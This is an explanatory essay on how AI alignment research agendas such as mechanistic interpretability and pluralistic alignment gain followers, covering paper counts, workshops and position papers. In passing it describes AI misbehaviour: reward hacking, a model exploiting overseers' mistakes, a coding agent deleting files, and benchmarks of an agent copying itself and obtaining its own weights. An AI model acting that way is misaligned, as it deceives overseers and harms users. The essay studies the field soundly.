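# How new AI alignment research agendas gain followers through workshops and position papers

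## What is an alignment research agenda, and how can its followers be counted?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend or value. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. Companies now use some version of it on nearly every commercial chatbot. Much of the other work in the field belongs to a research agenda, which is a named research programme with a stated problem, a set of questions and people who say they work on it. Researchers in chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, study whether a person or a second AI system can catch deception by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

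Another agenda, mechanistic interpretability, is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. Pluralistic alignment is the study of how an AI system should serve people whose values differ. Cooperative AI is the study of settings where several AI systems and people interact and their interests only partly coincide. These agendas have all gained followers since about 2020. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, is one of the oldest alignment agendas but has become a small part of the field.

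A new agenda often begins with a position paper, which argues for what a field should do instead of reporting a finished result. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field, has a separate track for such papers. *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) announced the track as new in December 2023. Reviewers need not agree with the author. Under ICML's 2026 rules, their criteria include whether the paper answers credible opposing views and makes clear who should do what next. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies published a position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, asking developers to consider how training choices affect whether a model's written reasoning stays readable.

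Workshops are meetings of one or more days on a single theme, often held alongside a large conference and with their own call for papers. For example, the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop planned a one-day meeting at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, with submissions due by 8 May. Their announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), invited work at any stage because the workshop is non-archival, meaning its papers do not enter the conference proceedings.

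A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for comparing systems or methods. One benchmark, RepliBench, tests whether an AI agent could copy itself without help, which would include obtaining its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and finding computers to run on. A system card is a company's report on the tests and risks of a model it releases. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 described outside evaluators' tests of whether the model could replicate itself and gather resources on its own.

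Lab adoption means a company's use of an agenda's methods or measures when training, testing or releasing its models. Uptake is a broader term for any visible growth in an agenda's papers, people, venues, funding or use.

The boundaries between agendas are partly a matter of taste. In its yearly "shallow review" of technical AI safety, Arb Research sorted the work of 2025 into about 70 agendas. Its reviewers grouped papers by similar methods, by similar aims, or by what they call "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The agendas differ a great deal in coherence. The list includes both Anthropic's Circuits work, a tightly organised interpretability programme, and "iterative alignment", the reviewers' name for everything companies do to nudge a model by optimising its output. The reviewers estimate that iterative alignment occupies more than 500 full-time staff, and they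 call it leaderless and unselfconscious. It is hardly an agenda by the definition above, since few of those staff would say they work on it. A ranking of agendas by size therefore depends a good deal on whether it includes work like this.

### Four conditions for a movement's success

Sociologists have long asked why some research programmes win followers. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, answered by treating such programmes as a kind of social movement. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. Such a movement has a more or less coherent programme and some organisation, and it lasts for a limited time. It is political because its success would move jobs, attention and money from some people to others. It may aim to raise a neglected topic,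 introduce a new theory or method, or redraw the boundary between fields. Frickel and Gross used a range of successful and failed cases to develop four propositions about the conditions under which movements emerge and succeed.

A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers have complaints about the main tendencies of their field. Status matters because dissent is risky for a career. Established scholars have the freedom and resources to bear that risk, according to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article. The notes give the example of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to Talcott Parsons led to a new school called ethnomethodology. In alignment, the signs would be senior researchers who publicly call the current approach inadequate and put their names on position papers.

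Once a movement exists, access to resources makes its success more likely. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) lists research funding, employment, prestige and access to rare equipment or data. For an alignment agenda, the rare equipment is computing power and access to the internals of large models, and AI companies control most of both.

Movements also need places where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits. Frickel and Gross mention laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments, as *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) notes in a critical discussion of their theory. In machine learning, the obvious counterparts are workshops, along with fellowships that pair a newcomer with a mentor.

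The remaining condition is framing, which means members must present their ideas in a way that resonates with concerns people in the field already have. This includes telling a history of the movement and distinguishing it from its competitors.

Discontent, resources, recruiting places and framing are four candidate drivers of the uptake of alignment agendas, but it is unclear how far to trust them. Muehlhauser describes the propositions as a starting point that fits the cases seen so far. In an interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel agreed that single case studies do not generalise and asked for work that compares movements across fields. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* goes further and objects to the phrase "general theory". It argues that Frickel and Gross identify circumstances that help or hinder movements but say little about how particular institutions and networks brought about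 a particular change.

The framing condition is nearly circular, because if an agenda spread, its framing must have resonated with somebody. Testing the condition requires evidence about the framing from before the agenda grew, or a comparison with an agenda that had an equally appealing framing but did not spread.

The definition also fits some alignment agendas better than others. *R5* interprets a programme that meets no resistance as ordinary science that needs no movement. RLHF met little resistance from companies, which had products to improve, and may have spread simply for commercial reasons.

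A more serious gap is that the four conditions leave out the quality of the work. Frickel argues that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient", and that the ones that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances. But an agenda may instead spread because it is tractable, meaning that ordinary effort on it yields visible progress. If a graduate student can run an interpretability method on a small open model and have a result in a month, the method will attract graduate students even when its champions are badly organised. Tractability therefore needs a test separate from the other four.

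### What the usual measures count

Nobody keeps a membership list for an agenda, so every count of its followers is really a count of something else.

Citations are the traditional measure, but probably the worst one for young agendas. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), a study of publication records in five parts of AI, suggests that an apparent decline in its data may be due to citation lag, meaning that papers published after 2020 had not had enough time to collect their citations. If five years can be too short, an agenda whose founding paper dates from 2024 or 2025 will look small next to mechanistic interpretability, whatever its real following. Comparing papers at the same age, say eighteen months after publication, removes part of this problem but does not correct for the growth of the field, which was several times larger in 2025 than in 2021.

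A citation is also weak evidence that someone follows an agenda. People cite a position paper to disagree with it, or because reviewers expect to see it in the introduction. Citations also come mostly from researchers in the same community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps the researchers behind 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and finds two camps, one concerned with safety and one with ethics, that mostly keep to themselves. It measures homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, at 83.1%, and finds that the links between the camps depend on a few people. A citation total doesn't show whether an agenda has followers in both camps, as supporters of pluralistic alignment might hope, or in only one.

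Counting papers by keyword is quicker. It produces an attention proxy, which is a yearly count of matching papers used to represent interest in an agenda. The two camps in *Mind the Gap!* disagree about what "alignment" means, so a search for the word returns papers using both meanings in unknown proportions. The search can also miss relevant papers, because some academics prefer "steerability" for much the same thing, as Arb Research found when it built its own search. If an old agenda gets a new name, a count based on that name starts years after the work did.

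Papers have also become easier to produce. In October 2025 arXiv, the preprint server where most machine-learning papers first appear, changed its practice for computer science. Its notice, *Attention Authors* (2025), requires position papers and surveys to pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. 404 Media reported that arXiv made the change because of a flood of papers that language models had made "fast and easy to write", and that arXiv regarded it as firmer enforcement of existing rules. The flood can raise a keyword count with no increase in followers, while the new practice delays or removes the kind of paper that agendas begin with. Counts of position papers on arXiv for 2024 and 2026 are therefore not comparable.

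Counting conference papers avoids some of this, because reviewers have filtered them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. Safety papers rose from 31 in 2021 to 744 in 2025, or from 0.7% to 6.1% of accepted papers. The count excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which the paper acknowledges make up a large part of safety work. This makes AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its users, look much smaller than it is. The conference count has nine papers on control over the entire period, while Arb Research lists 22 outputs on control for 2025 alone.

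The same study found that five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a verified link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the compilers could retrieve had one. Most of the growth, then, has come from authors outside the dedicated groups. Some of them have presumably taken up an agenda for good, while others wrote one paper in its vocabulary because the topic was popular, and a venue count doesn't distinguish between the two.

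Headcounts come closest to what the word "follower" suggests, and they show much slower growth than paper counts. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Over the same three years, the number of safety papers at the three conferences grew fifteenfold. But these headcounts are one analyst's estimates, and they depend on whom one includes. Arb Research's figure for iterative alignment alone is more than 500, which is close to the 2025 total for all technical AI safety.

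Grants show what a funder wanted more of, but researchers may have done something else. They also leave out the salaries AI companies pay their own safety staff, a serious omission for interpretability in particular. Published totals tend to mix money already paid with budgets and promises.

Lab adoption is in one respect the best evidence, since a company that runs a test before every release is spending staff time on it. It is also the hardest evidence to get, because companies choose what to disclose. Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI in 2025, although it could list half a dozen safety teams there. If a system card does not mention a method, the company may not use it, or may use it without reporting it. Very successful methods can also go unreported, because everyone uses them and nobody thinks they are worth mentioning.

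### The genealogy dataset

Much of the numerical evidence on individual agendas comes from a genealogy of AI safety research that its compiler published in July 2026. It consists of a table of events and a set of paper counts, and the two have different weaknesses.

The table lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, involving 129 actors (researchers, funders, companies and government bodies) and 18 directions, which correspond roughly to agendas. Each row gives a single fact, such as the founding of an organisation, a publication, a grant or a public statement, with its year, its source and the compiler's confidence in it. The sources include preprints, company reports, tax filings, government pages and archived websites.

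To count papers, the compiler queried arXiv for 23 directions. Each query searches titles and abstracts in suitable subject categories for several synonyms and sorts the results by year of submission. One paper can match several queries, so adding up the directions would count some papers more than once. The compiler therefore ran another query that combines safety-specific phrases and returns each paper once, and treats the size of this deduplicated safety corpus as the only reliable figure for the whole field.

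Some of the early queries returned many unrelated papers. The bare word "interpretability" matched papers from almost all of general machine learning, and the count fell severalfold when the compiler dropped it and kept narrower terms (mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders, probing). A query for truthfulness returned ordinary work on factual errors in language models, so the compiler left it out of the field total. Every series now has a label for low, medium or high noise. Some directions are also subsets of others, so papers on steering a model through its internal activations count under both interpretability and their own heading.

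The compiler warns that paper counts are a proxy and that their trends are more reliable than their absolute values. The compiler also warns that the number of events listed for a year reflects how hard they searched, and they searched recent years far more thoroughly. The table has five events other than grants for 2005 to 2012 and 82 for the two and a half years from January 2024. Explanations of why something happened are the compiler's own interpretation. The money figures mix private grants, government budgets and corporate funds, and the table has no separate field for grant recipients, so money can be traced from a funder to a research direction but not to a recipient.

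The compiler of the event table drew on Arb Research's shallow reviews for the research milestones of 2024 and 2025. Agreement between the table and the reviews about what mattered in those years is therefore not independent evidence.

### Interpretability against its own field

Mechanistic interpretability shows what these counts can and cannot support. The counts for the field, for interpretability and for RLHF run as follows.

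| arXiv papers per year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplicated safety corpus | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 | 10.9 times |
| Interpretability query | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 | 9.5 times |
| RLHF query | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 | 71 times |

The number of interpretability papers grew nearly tenfold in four years, slightly less than the growth of the field as a whole. Interpretability lagged for most of that period. By 2024 its count had grown 3.7 times since 2021, while the whole corpus had grown 6.2 times. Nearly all of the catching up came in 2025. An agenda in a fast-growing field can grow by several hundred per cent without any particular appeal of its own, so any search for what drove its growth should first adjust for the growth of the field.

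RLHF is the clear exception. Its count rose more than sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and grew much faster than the field through 2024. In 2025 it grew by a factor of 1.8, about the same as everything else.

The figure of 71 times is probably still too high. It starts from 25 papers in 2021, and if the search missed ten relevant papers from that year, the factor drops to about 51. It may have missed some, because the query includes "preference optimization" and DPO (direct preference optimisation, a simpler alternative to RLHF), and DPO dates from 2023. A search that uses 2025 vocabulary finds recent work more easily than older work on the same problem. The same bias affects interpretability, where "sparse autoencoders" became a common term only in the last few years. No plausible correction would bring RLHF's growth down to the field's rate, but a modest one would put interpretability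 clearly below that rate.

Dividing the 657 interpretability papers from 2025 by the 3,813 papers in the safety corpus gives 17%, but this is not interpretability's share of safety research, because the two counts come from separate queries and a paper can match one without matching the other. A paper that trains a sparse autoencoder on a language model but uses no safety phrase in its abstract, for example, is counted as interpretability but left out of the corpus. The mismatch must be large for RLHF, since many of those papers are about improving products and are by people who would not think of themselves as doing safety research, so the RLHF ratio of 47% is close to meaningless. Growth rates are less affected than shares, provided that the mismatch stays about the same from year to year, which nobody has checked.

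True shares require a single set of papers, each with exactly one label. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, built one from 69,290 papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, again using a language model on titles and abstracts. Interpretability fell from 55.9% of the safety papers in their data in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, and agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

Those steep declines are in share, and they came as the number of safety papers grew from about 35 in 2020 (0.5% of 6,946 papers) to about 1,290 in 2025 (6.4% of 20,160). The share for agent foundations fell steeply, but its estimated output at these conferences changed little, from roughly six papers to roughly eight. Whether the agenda appears to have faded therefore depends on whether one measures its share or its number of papers.

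Silva and Oduro say that definitions are their main design decision, and a comparison with *How much of ML research is about AI safety* supports this. The two studies cover many of the same conferences and agree closely on the size of safety research in 2025, at 6.4% and 6.1% of accepted papers. But they disagree about its composition in the early years. Silva and Oduro classify more than half of safety papers in 2020 as interpretability. In the other study, adversarial robustness, the defence of models against inputs made to fool them, was the largest area until interpretability passed it in 2023. Silva and Oduro put robustness work on narrow or already deployed models in a separate class outside safety, which probably explains the difference. Interpretability therefore kept pace with the field by one count, lost ground by another, and overtook the leading area by a third. All three counts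 show its absolute numbers rising, but they agree on little else.

A broader definition changes the total by an order of magnitude. *How we define AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks AI research, explains that ETO had to write its own definition because the field has no widely accepted standard for what counts. ETO's table of countries, *AI safety*, lists 11,829 articles with an American author for 2019 to 2024 and gives these as 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles. The deduplicated corpus in the genealogy has fewer than 4,000 for 2021 to 2024. The counts still move in the same direction. ETO's earlier update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reported an especially big jump in 2023, when both the genealogy's corpus and the number of safety papers at the three conferences roughly doubled. Growth over time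 within one source is therefore fairly safe to use, but absolute counts and comparisons across sources are not.

### The bias toward legible work

Arb Research designed its review for 2025 to cover more than a keyword search would. Its team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, the posts on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment research) and a year of Twitter. This produced about 3,300 candidate links. A language model sorted them first, then people went through the results by hand, leaving about 800. The team spent around two hours on each entry and sent the draft to about 60 people in the field for comment.

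The number of links in the reviews doesn't measure the field's growth. It rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the reviewers estimate that the field grew by around 20% a year and say they "looked harder".

More importantly, they tried to include early-stage ideas that nobody can yet write up, but report that they generally failed and "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", by which they mean things one can already write a paper on. Every measure above that depends on published work has the same limitation. A problem that is hard to write papers about will have few citations, keyword hits and conference acceptances, however many people are thinking about it and however much its solution matters. This makes it hard to tell from the available counts whether the field streetlights, that is, works on problems because they are easy to work on and not because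 their solutions are needed. The counts would lean toward easy problems even if researchers divided their time perfectly.

The 2025 review lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and ten for agent foundations, which studies the theory of agency. Part of the gap comes from how many people work on each agenda, and part arises because a few months of work usually produces a paper in sparse coding but often doesn't in agent foundations. The list doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

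## What does a position paper do for an agenda?

A problem often becomes easier to understand because somebody has described it well. In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to do this for accidents in machine learning, meaning harmful behaviour that no designer intended. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), named and defined five problems, reviewed earlier work on each and suggested experiments. It offered no new method. Conference tracks for position papers came years later, but many agenda papers still follow much the same plan.

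### Names, definitions and open questions

Amodei and colleagues sorted the five problems by where a design goes wrong and illustrated them all with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries things out and a formula called the reward function scores the results.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The reward ignores things that matter | Knocks over a vase because that is faster |
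| Reward hacking | The reward has a loophole | Covers up a mess so that it no longer sees it |
| Scalable oversight | The true goal is too costly to check often | Cannot ask about the owner of every stray item |
| Safe exploration | Trial and error does damage | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The world differs from the training environment | Uses office habits on a factory floor |

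Not all of these names were new. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which built small simulated worlds for testing such problems, traces distributional shift to a work from 2009 and safe exploration to one from 2014. For side effects, it cites Amodei and colleagues (2016). So the 2016 paper gave later authors a definition to cite for one topic and grouped it with some older topics. The grouping probably helped recruit researchers, since people who already studied safe exploration could now say they worked on AI safety without changing their research.

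The section on side effects shows how a paper can give other researchers a question to work on. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. Its designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else the robot might break. The designer could instead penalise the robot according to how far the room is from its starting state, but then the robot will also resist changes that other people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, so the robot isn't penalised for what would have happened anyway. But standing still isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is holding something heavy.

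Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising "empowerment", which measures how much information an agent's possible actions carry about its future state. They point out that a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. A doctoral student who reads these pages learns several first ideas, why each one fails, and roughly what a better one would have to do.

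The paper proposed experiments for each problem but left others to build the tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* built some of them the next year. It ran two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms in its test environments and found that, with some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward. They failed where that reward differed from what the designer wanted, as expected, because neither had any mechanism for detecting the difference.

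### Who signed it, and who recommended it

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that public discussion of accidents had become speculative and imprecise because it dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. It argued that practical problems with current methods were a better starting point. This framing was deliberately aimed at machine-learning researchers who found talk of superintelligence off-putting.

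Three endorsements of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are dated 22 June 2016. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced the paper on Google's research blog as a way to ground safety concerns in real machine-learning research. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, called it a milestone in setting concrete objectives. Karnofsky (2016), in a post of the same title as the paper for the funder Open Philanthropy, recommended it to anyone who wanted to know what research the funder would be most excited to support.

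These posts are useful because they record the framing before the growth it might explain. They are much weaker evidence of independent interest, because Olah co-wrote the paper and Karnofsky disclosed that four of its six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. The paper had a company's publicity and a funder's approval within days of its release, so its later reputation can't show how widely a good list of problems would have spread without that support.

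### What became of the five problems

Growth was slow at first. In 2019, three years after the paper came out, the three conferences covered in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* accepted only nine safety papers in total. This suggests that well-known authors, a clear list and a sympathetic funder were not enough to attract mainstream researchers quickly.

Side effects became the subject of a small literature. One of the gridworld tasks requires an agent to reach a location without making changes to its surroundings that it cannot undo. By the time *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* appeared in 2020, researchers had several proposed methods and SafeLife, a richer set of test environments. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper" and reports partial success with inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward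 as an incomplete guide to what the designer wants.

In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of work the company wanted other people to do, had no heading for side effects or safe exploration. This is most likely because researchers had moved from agents in simulated rooms to language models, where a robot knocking over a vase had no obvious counterpart. The same kind of mistake is still possible, for example if a coding agent deletes someone's files to finish sooner.

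Distributional shift appears in the list mainly as a difficulty for other methods, such as monitors that read a model's internal activity. Scalable oversight has its own heading, but the problem under it has changed. In 2016 the problem, which the paper's abstract calls "scalable supervision", was that checking the true goal took too many resources. Anthropic uses "scalable oversight" to mean supervising systems that may be smarter than their supervisors. Limited resources are still a difficulty, as are disagreement among experts and systematic mistakes by overseers that a model could learn to exploit. Anthropic compares a model exploiting these mistakes to a student who learns which wrong answers a less intelligent teacher will mark as right. This is close to reward hacking, so two of the five original problems have partly merged.

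Both terms are still in use. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) uses them to describe an honoured paper on what happens when developers train a language model against a lie detector. A search for "scalable oversight" across the decade would therefore find a continuous agenda, although people at the start of the decade were working on noticeably different problems from people at the end.

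### The survey and the wish list

Once an agenda has a name, a paper can help by dividing up the remaining work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Lee Sharkey and more than two dozen co-authors published in January 2025, did this for a field that was already well established. It reviews the field's unsolved problems and groups them into improvements to the methods, uses of the methods for particular goals, and social questions around the work. The long author list showed newcomers that people from many groups accepted this division. But that many co-authors also have little reason to say that one person's problem matters less than another's.

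Anthropic made its list more simply, by asking members of its Alignment Science team to describe open problems they thought important and then sorting the answers into categories. Anthropic calls the result a "tasting menu" and says it is not offering to coordinate or support the work. Many entries are directions the company would like to see pursued but lacks the capacity to pursue itself.

Such a list gives readers a hint about demand. It covers work researchers can do now that AI developers will find useful later, which a developer is well placed to identify. But it leaves out work whose main users would be regulators, courts or the public. It also treats the newer agendas unevenly. Chain-of-thought faithfulness, which concerns whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, has its own heading, and Anthropic calls it "important but underexplored". For mechanistic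 interpretability, Anthropic refers readers to its interpretability team's blog and asks for other approaches to understanding models. Failures among many interacting agents, a central concern of cooperative AI, come last under "Miscellaneous", and pluralistic alignment has no heading.

The list shows what some Anthropic employees wanted at one time. Anthropic might not adopt the results, and a researcher who followed the list would still have to find funding elsewhere.

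### The conference tracks

ICML's programme chairs wrote in their announcement of the 2024 conference that many of the field's most important discussions were taking place outside traditional technical papers, and that they wanted a position track to bring some of these into the conference (Kolter, Heller and colleagues, *ICML 2024*). The track had 75 papers in its first year (ICML, 2024) and 73 in its second (ICML, 2025). The main track grew from about 2,600 papers to 3,260 over the same period, so the position track's relative size shrank. The 2026 fact sheet lists 6,552 accepted papers out of 24,661 submissions to the main track, but gives no separate figure for position papers (ICML, 2026).

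NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences, opened its own position paper track in 2025. In *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, the chairs, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), reported that they received 657 submissions and rejected 140 (21%) at the first screening. They turned away "semi-technical" papers, which typically urged the community to adopt the authors' own technique and supported this with benchmark results. After withdrawals, 496 papers remained, and the conference accepted 40 of them, about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). The organisers wanted a few papers that could start a broad public discussion. They passed over some with high technical merit because the topic needed specialised knowledge or the paper focused on methods.

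That preference is awkward for alignment, where a new agenda often combines an argument with a technique. For example, a paper that urges companies to monitor their models' internal activity, and includes a monitor to show that this is feasible, is a borderline case.

In 2026, the new chairs acknowledged that many people had perceived a bias against technical topics, and arranged to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks (NeurIPS, 2026). The criteria now put more weight on how well a paper argues its position, whereas the 2025 track put more on its potential to start a discussion. The chairs also aimed for an acceptance rate more consistent with the rest of the conference, which would mean accepting more than 8% of papers.

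Some older agenda papers would still have trouble being accepted as position papers. NeurIPS asks for a title that states the position, limits papers to nine pages and excludes literature reviews. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* doesn't state a position in its title, and to fit the page limit it would have to lose much of the detail that made its questions usable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* would be excluded as a review. ICML also wants the position in the title and requires it to be non-obvious and falsifiable.

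Another difficulty for the 2026 track was that language models can write position papers. NeurIPS allowed authors to use AI for copy-editing but required people to write most of the text. NeurIPS (2026) describes how the chairs checked this with Pangram, a commercial detector that they used to divide each paper into passages of about 100 words and estimate whether AI wrote each one. They rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions. Of these, 77 were rejected because the detector flagged at least 90% of the passages, and 101 because of lower scores combined with other evidence, such as an author's statement that they had used no AI. For another 123 papers, the chairs asked the authors to prove that they had developed the content themselves.

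The problem was far worse for position papers than for papers with data. On its standard setting, which uses longer passages, Pangram flagged every passage in 28.2% of the position papers (273 of 969), compared with 2.1% of a sample from the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, and 8.2% of position papers a year earlier. If that 8.2% holds for all 657 submissions in 2025, fully flagged papers rose by about 220 while total submissions rose by 312, so fully flagged papers would account for around 70% of the track's growth. Some of the people who submitted them would no doubt have submitted something anyway, but the rise in submissions is a bad measure of how many more people have a position to argue.

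### What kind of paper the tracks publish

*An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) used a language model to classify the 191 submissions from 2025 whose texts and reviews were public. The model labelled 143 of them (74.9%) "reformist", meaning they mainly propose to improve an existing practice, and 33 (17.3%) "normative", meaning they mainly propose a new direction. One human annotator who couldn't see the model's labels agreed with 81% of them.

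The figure probably holds even though most of the papers that NeurIPS rejected are not public. The sample includes every accepted paper from both conferences, and the acceptance rates in the audit imply that about 85 of those 113 papers, also 75%, were reformist.

Reviewers did not seem to mind ambition, since the normative papers averaged 6.29 on a ten-point scale and the reformist ones 6.24. Yang and colleagues think the shortage begins with the authors. Anyone can check a criticism of a benchmark by running an experiment, while a junior researcher who proposes an untried direction may look like a speculator to a hiring committee. Their explanation is plausible, but the audit has no evidence on why people chose their topics. The awards at ICML 2026 fit the pattern, though two papers are weak evidence. Agarwal and colleagues report that the prize went to Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann for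 arguing that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, and that the honourable mention went to a paper criticising research on deepfakes.

Yang and colleagues also claim that research agendas rarely shift through argument alone, and that the papers which do shift them give other people something to build on or test, such as a benchmark proposal or a measurement protocol. This larger claim deserves more suspicion because it rests on a comparison with seven famous cases, including *Concrete Problems*, that they picked because they had succeeded. The comparison can't show how many papers with equally usable tools failed to shift an agenda. One of the seven, Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, is a short essay about a pattern in the history of AI and proposes no benchmark or measurement protocol.

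The contrast with 2025 is also less sharp than it looks. None of the famous papers counts as normative by the audit's own criteria, so a low share of normative papers is weak evidence about whether the tracks can start an agenda. *Concrete Problems* proposed a set of experiments, and 32 of the 191 papers also centre on a proposed experiment. The claim does fit the history of side effects, a problem others took up by building environments and methods.

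### Whether acceptance matters

Influential agenda papers have mostly reached readers without first going through peer review. *Concrete Problems* circulated as a preprint with a post on a company blog. The 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability also circulated as a preprint, and Anthropic's list is a blog post. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* appeared in ICML's first position track, but its preprint came out months earlier.

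Acceptance of a position paper probably adds little for readers already in the field, but it may matter more to people outside it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, free of academia's baggage but perhaps also without some of its strengths. A paper in the proceedings gives a university researcher something to show a hiring committee and puts the argument before people who don't read the Alignment Forum.

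arXiv's new peer-review requirement raised the stakes, because it reverses the order in which *Concrete Problems* and the monitorability paper reached the public. Companies can still publish on their own sites and be read. A graduate student with a new agenda and no affiliation has fewer ways round the rule, so the tracks have become more important to the people who have least standing to begin with.

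The organisers of the pilot year at NeurIPS said they rejected some high-scoring papers partly because they wanted to present so few. Comparing later citations of those papers with citations of accepted papers that had similar scores could give a rough estimate of how much acceptance adds to a paper's citations. The estimate would be less reliable if authors resubmitted their rejected papers elsewhere.

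### Forums, careers and prizes

The AI safety community also has its own ways of circulating papers. In a qualitative study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research itself, and prize competitions. They asked how the community sustains itself, using the idea of an epistemic culture, meaning a group's shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

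One illustration is an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates about the future of AI on online forums, then takes a job building language models at a technology company. In their spare time, the student reads safety papers that people post on the same forums. On this account, a position paper works partly because its readers have already met its assumptions elsewhere. A prize works much like a list of open questions, but it also offers money.

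Ahmed and colleagues argue that community-building and research reinforce each other, and that members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the ideas with them. Later commentary has tended to build on this account. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, for example, uses it to describe a culture behind much of today's research and policymaking. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes a broader charge from Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf's introduction to the same issue of *First Monday*, that the power and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what mainstream computer science can publish. The 2026 ICML prize shows that a leading conference will reward criticism of alignment research, though the winning paper was not about any individual company.

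The study describes how ideas could spread through these channels, but it can't show how much the channels contribute. Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth and set aside parallel ones such as AI ethics, so they have no field without forums and prizes to compare it with. Their account also fits the early years better than the recent ones, since most recent conference papers on safety have no verified link to the field's organisations and funders. Some of the people who wrote those papers may well read the forums, but nobody has traced how they came to work on safety.

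## How did pluralistic alignment grow from one paper into a workshop series?

Pluralistic alignment takes most of its vocabulary from a February 2024 preprint, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). Its twelve authors, who worked at the University of Washington, Stanford, MIT and the Allen Institute for AI, began by criticizing RLHF for fitting a model to an average preference, which treats disagreement between people as noise. They thought this disagreement was information worth keeping, and asked how exactly a system could be pluralistic and how a benchmark could measure it.

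Some of the group had already worked on the problem in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), which produced a dataset that pairs everyday situations with the values, rights and duties relevant to them. The same contract from DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped pay for both papers.

### One question, three definitions

The Roadmap defines three kinds of pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, explains them using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose some residents want to expand them broadly, some want to expand them with exemptions, and others want to keep access as it is.

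An Overton-pluralistic model presents all three views. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If R is the set of all pairs of a question and a reasonable answer to it, the window for a question x is

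W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

and the model should output the whole of W(x) and nothing outside it. The difficulty is in deciding what belongs to R. Someone has to judge whether "ban all private cars by next year" is a reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and requiring a minimum level of support, perhaps with extra rules for safety. If the threshold is too low, the model gives fringe views the same standing as widely held ones.

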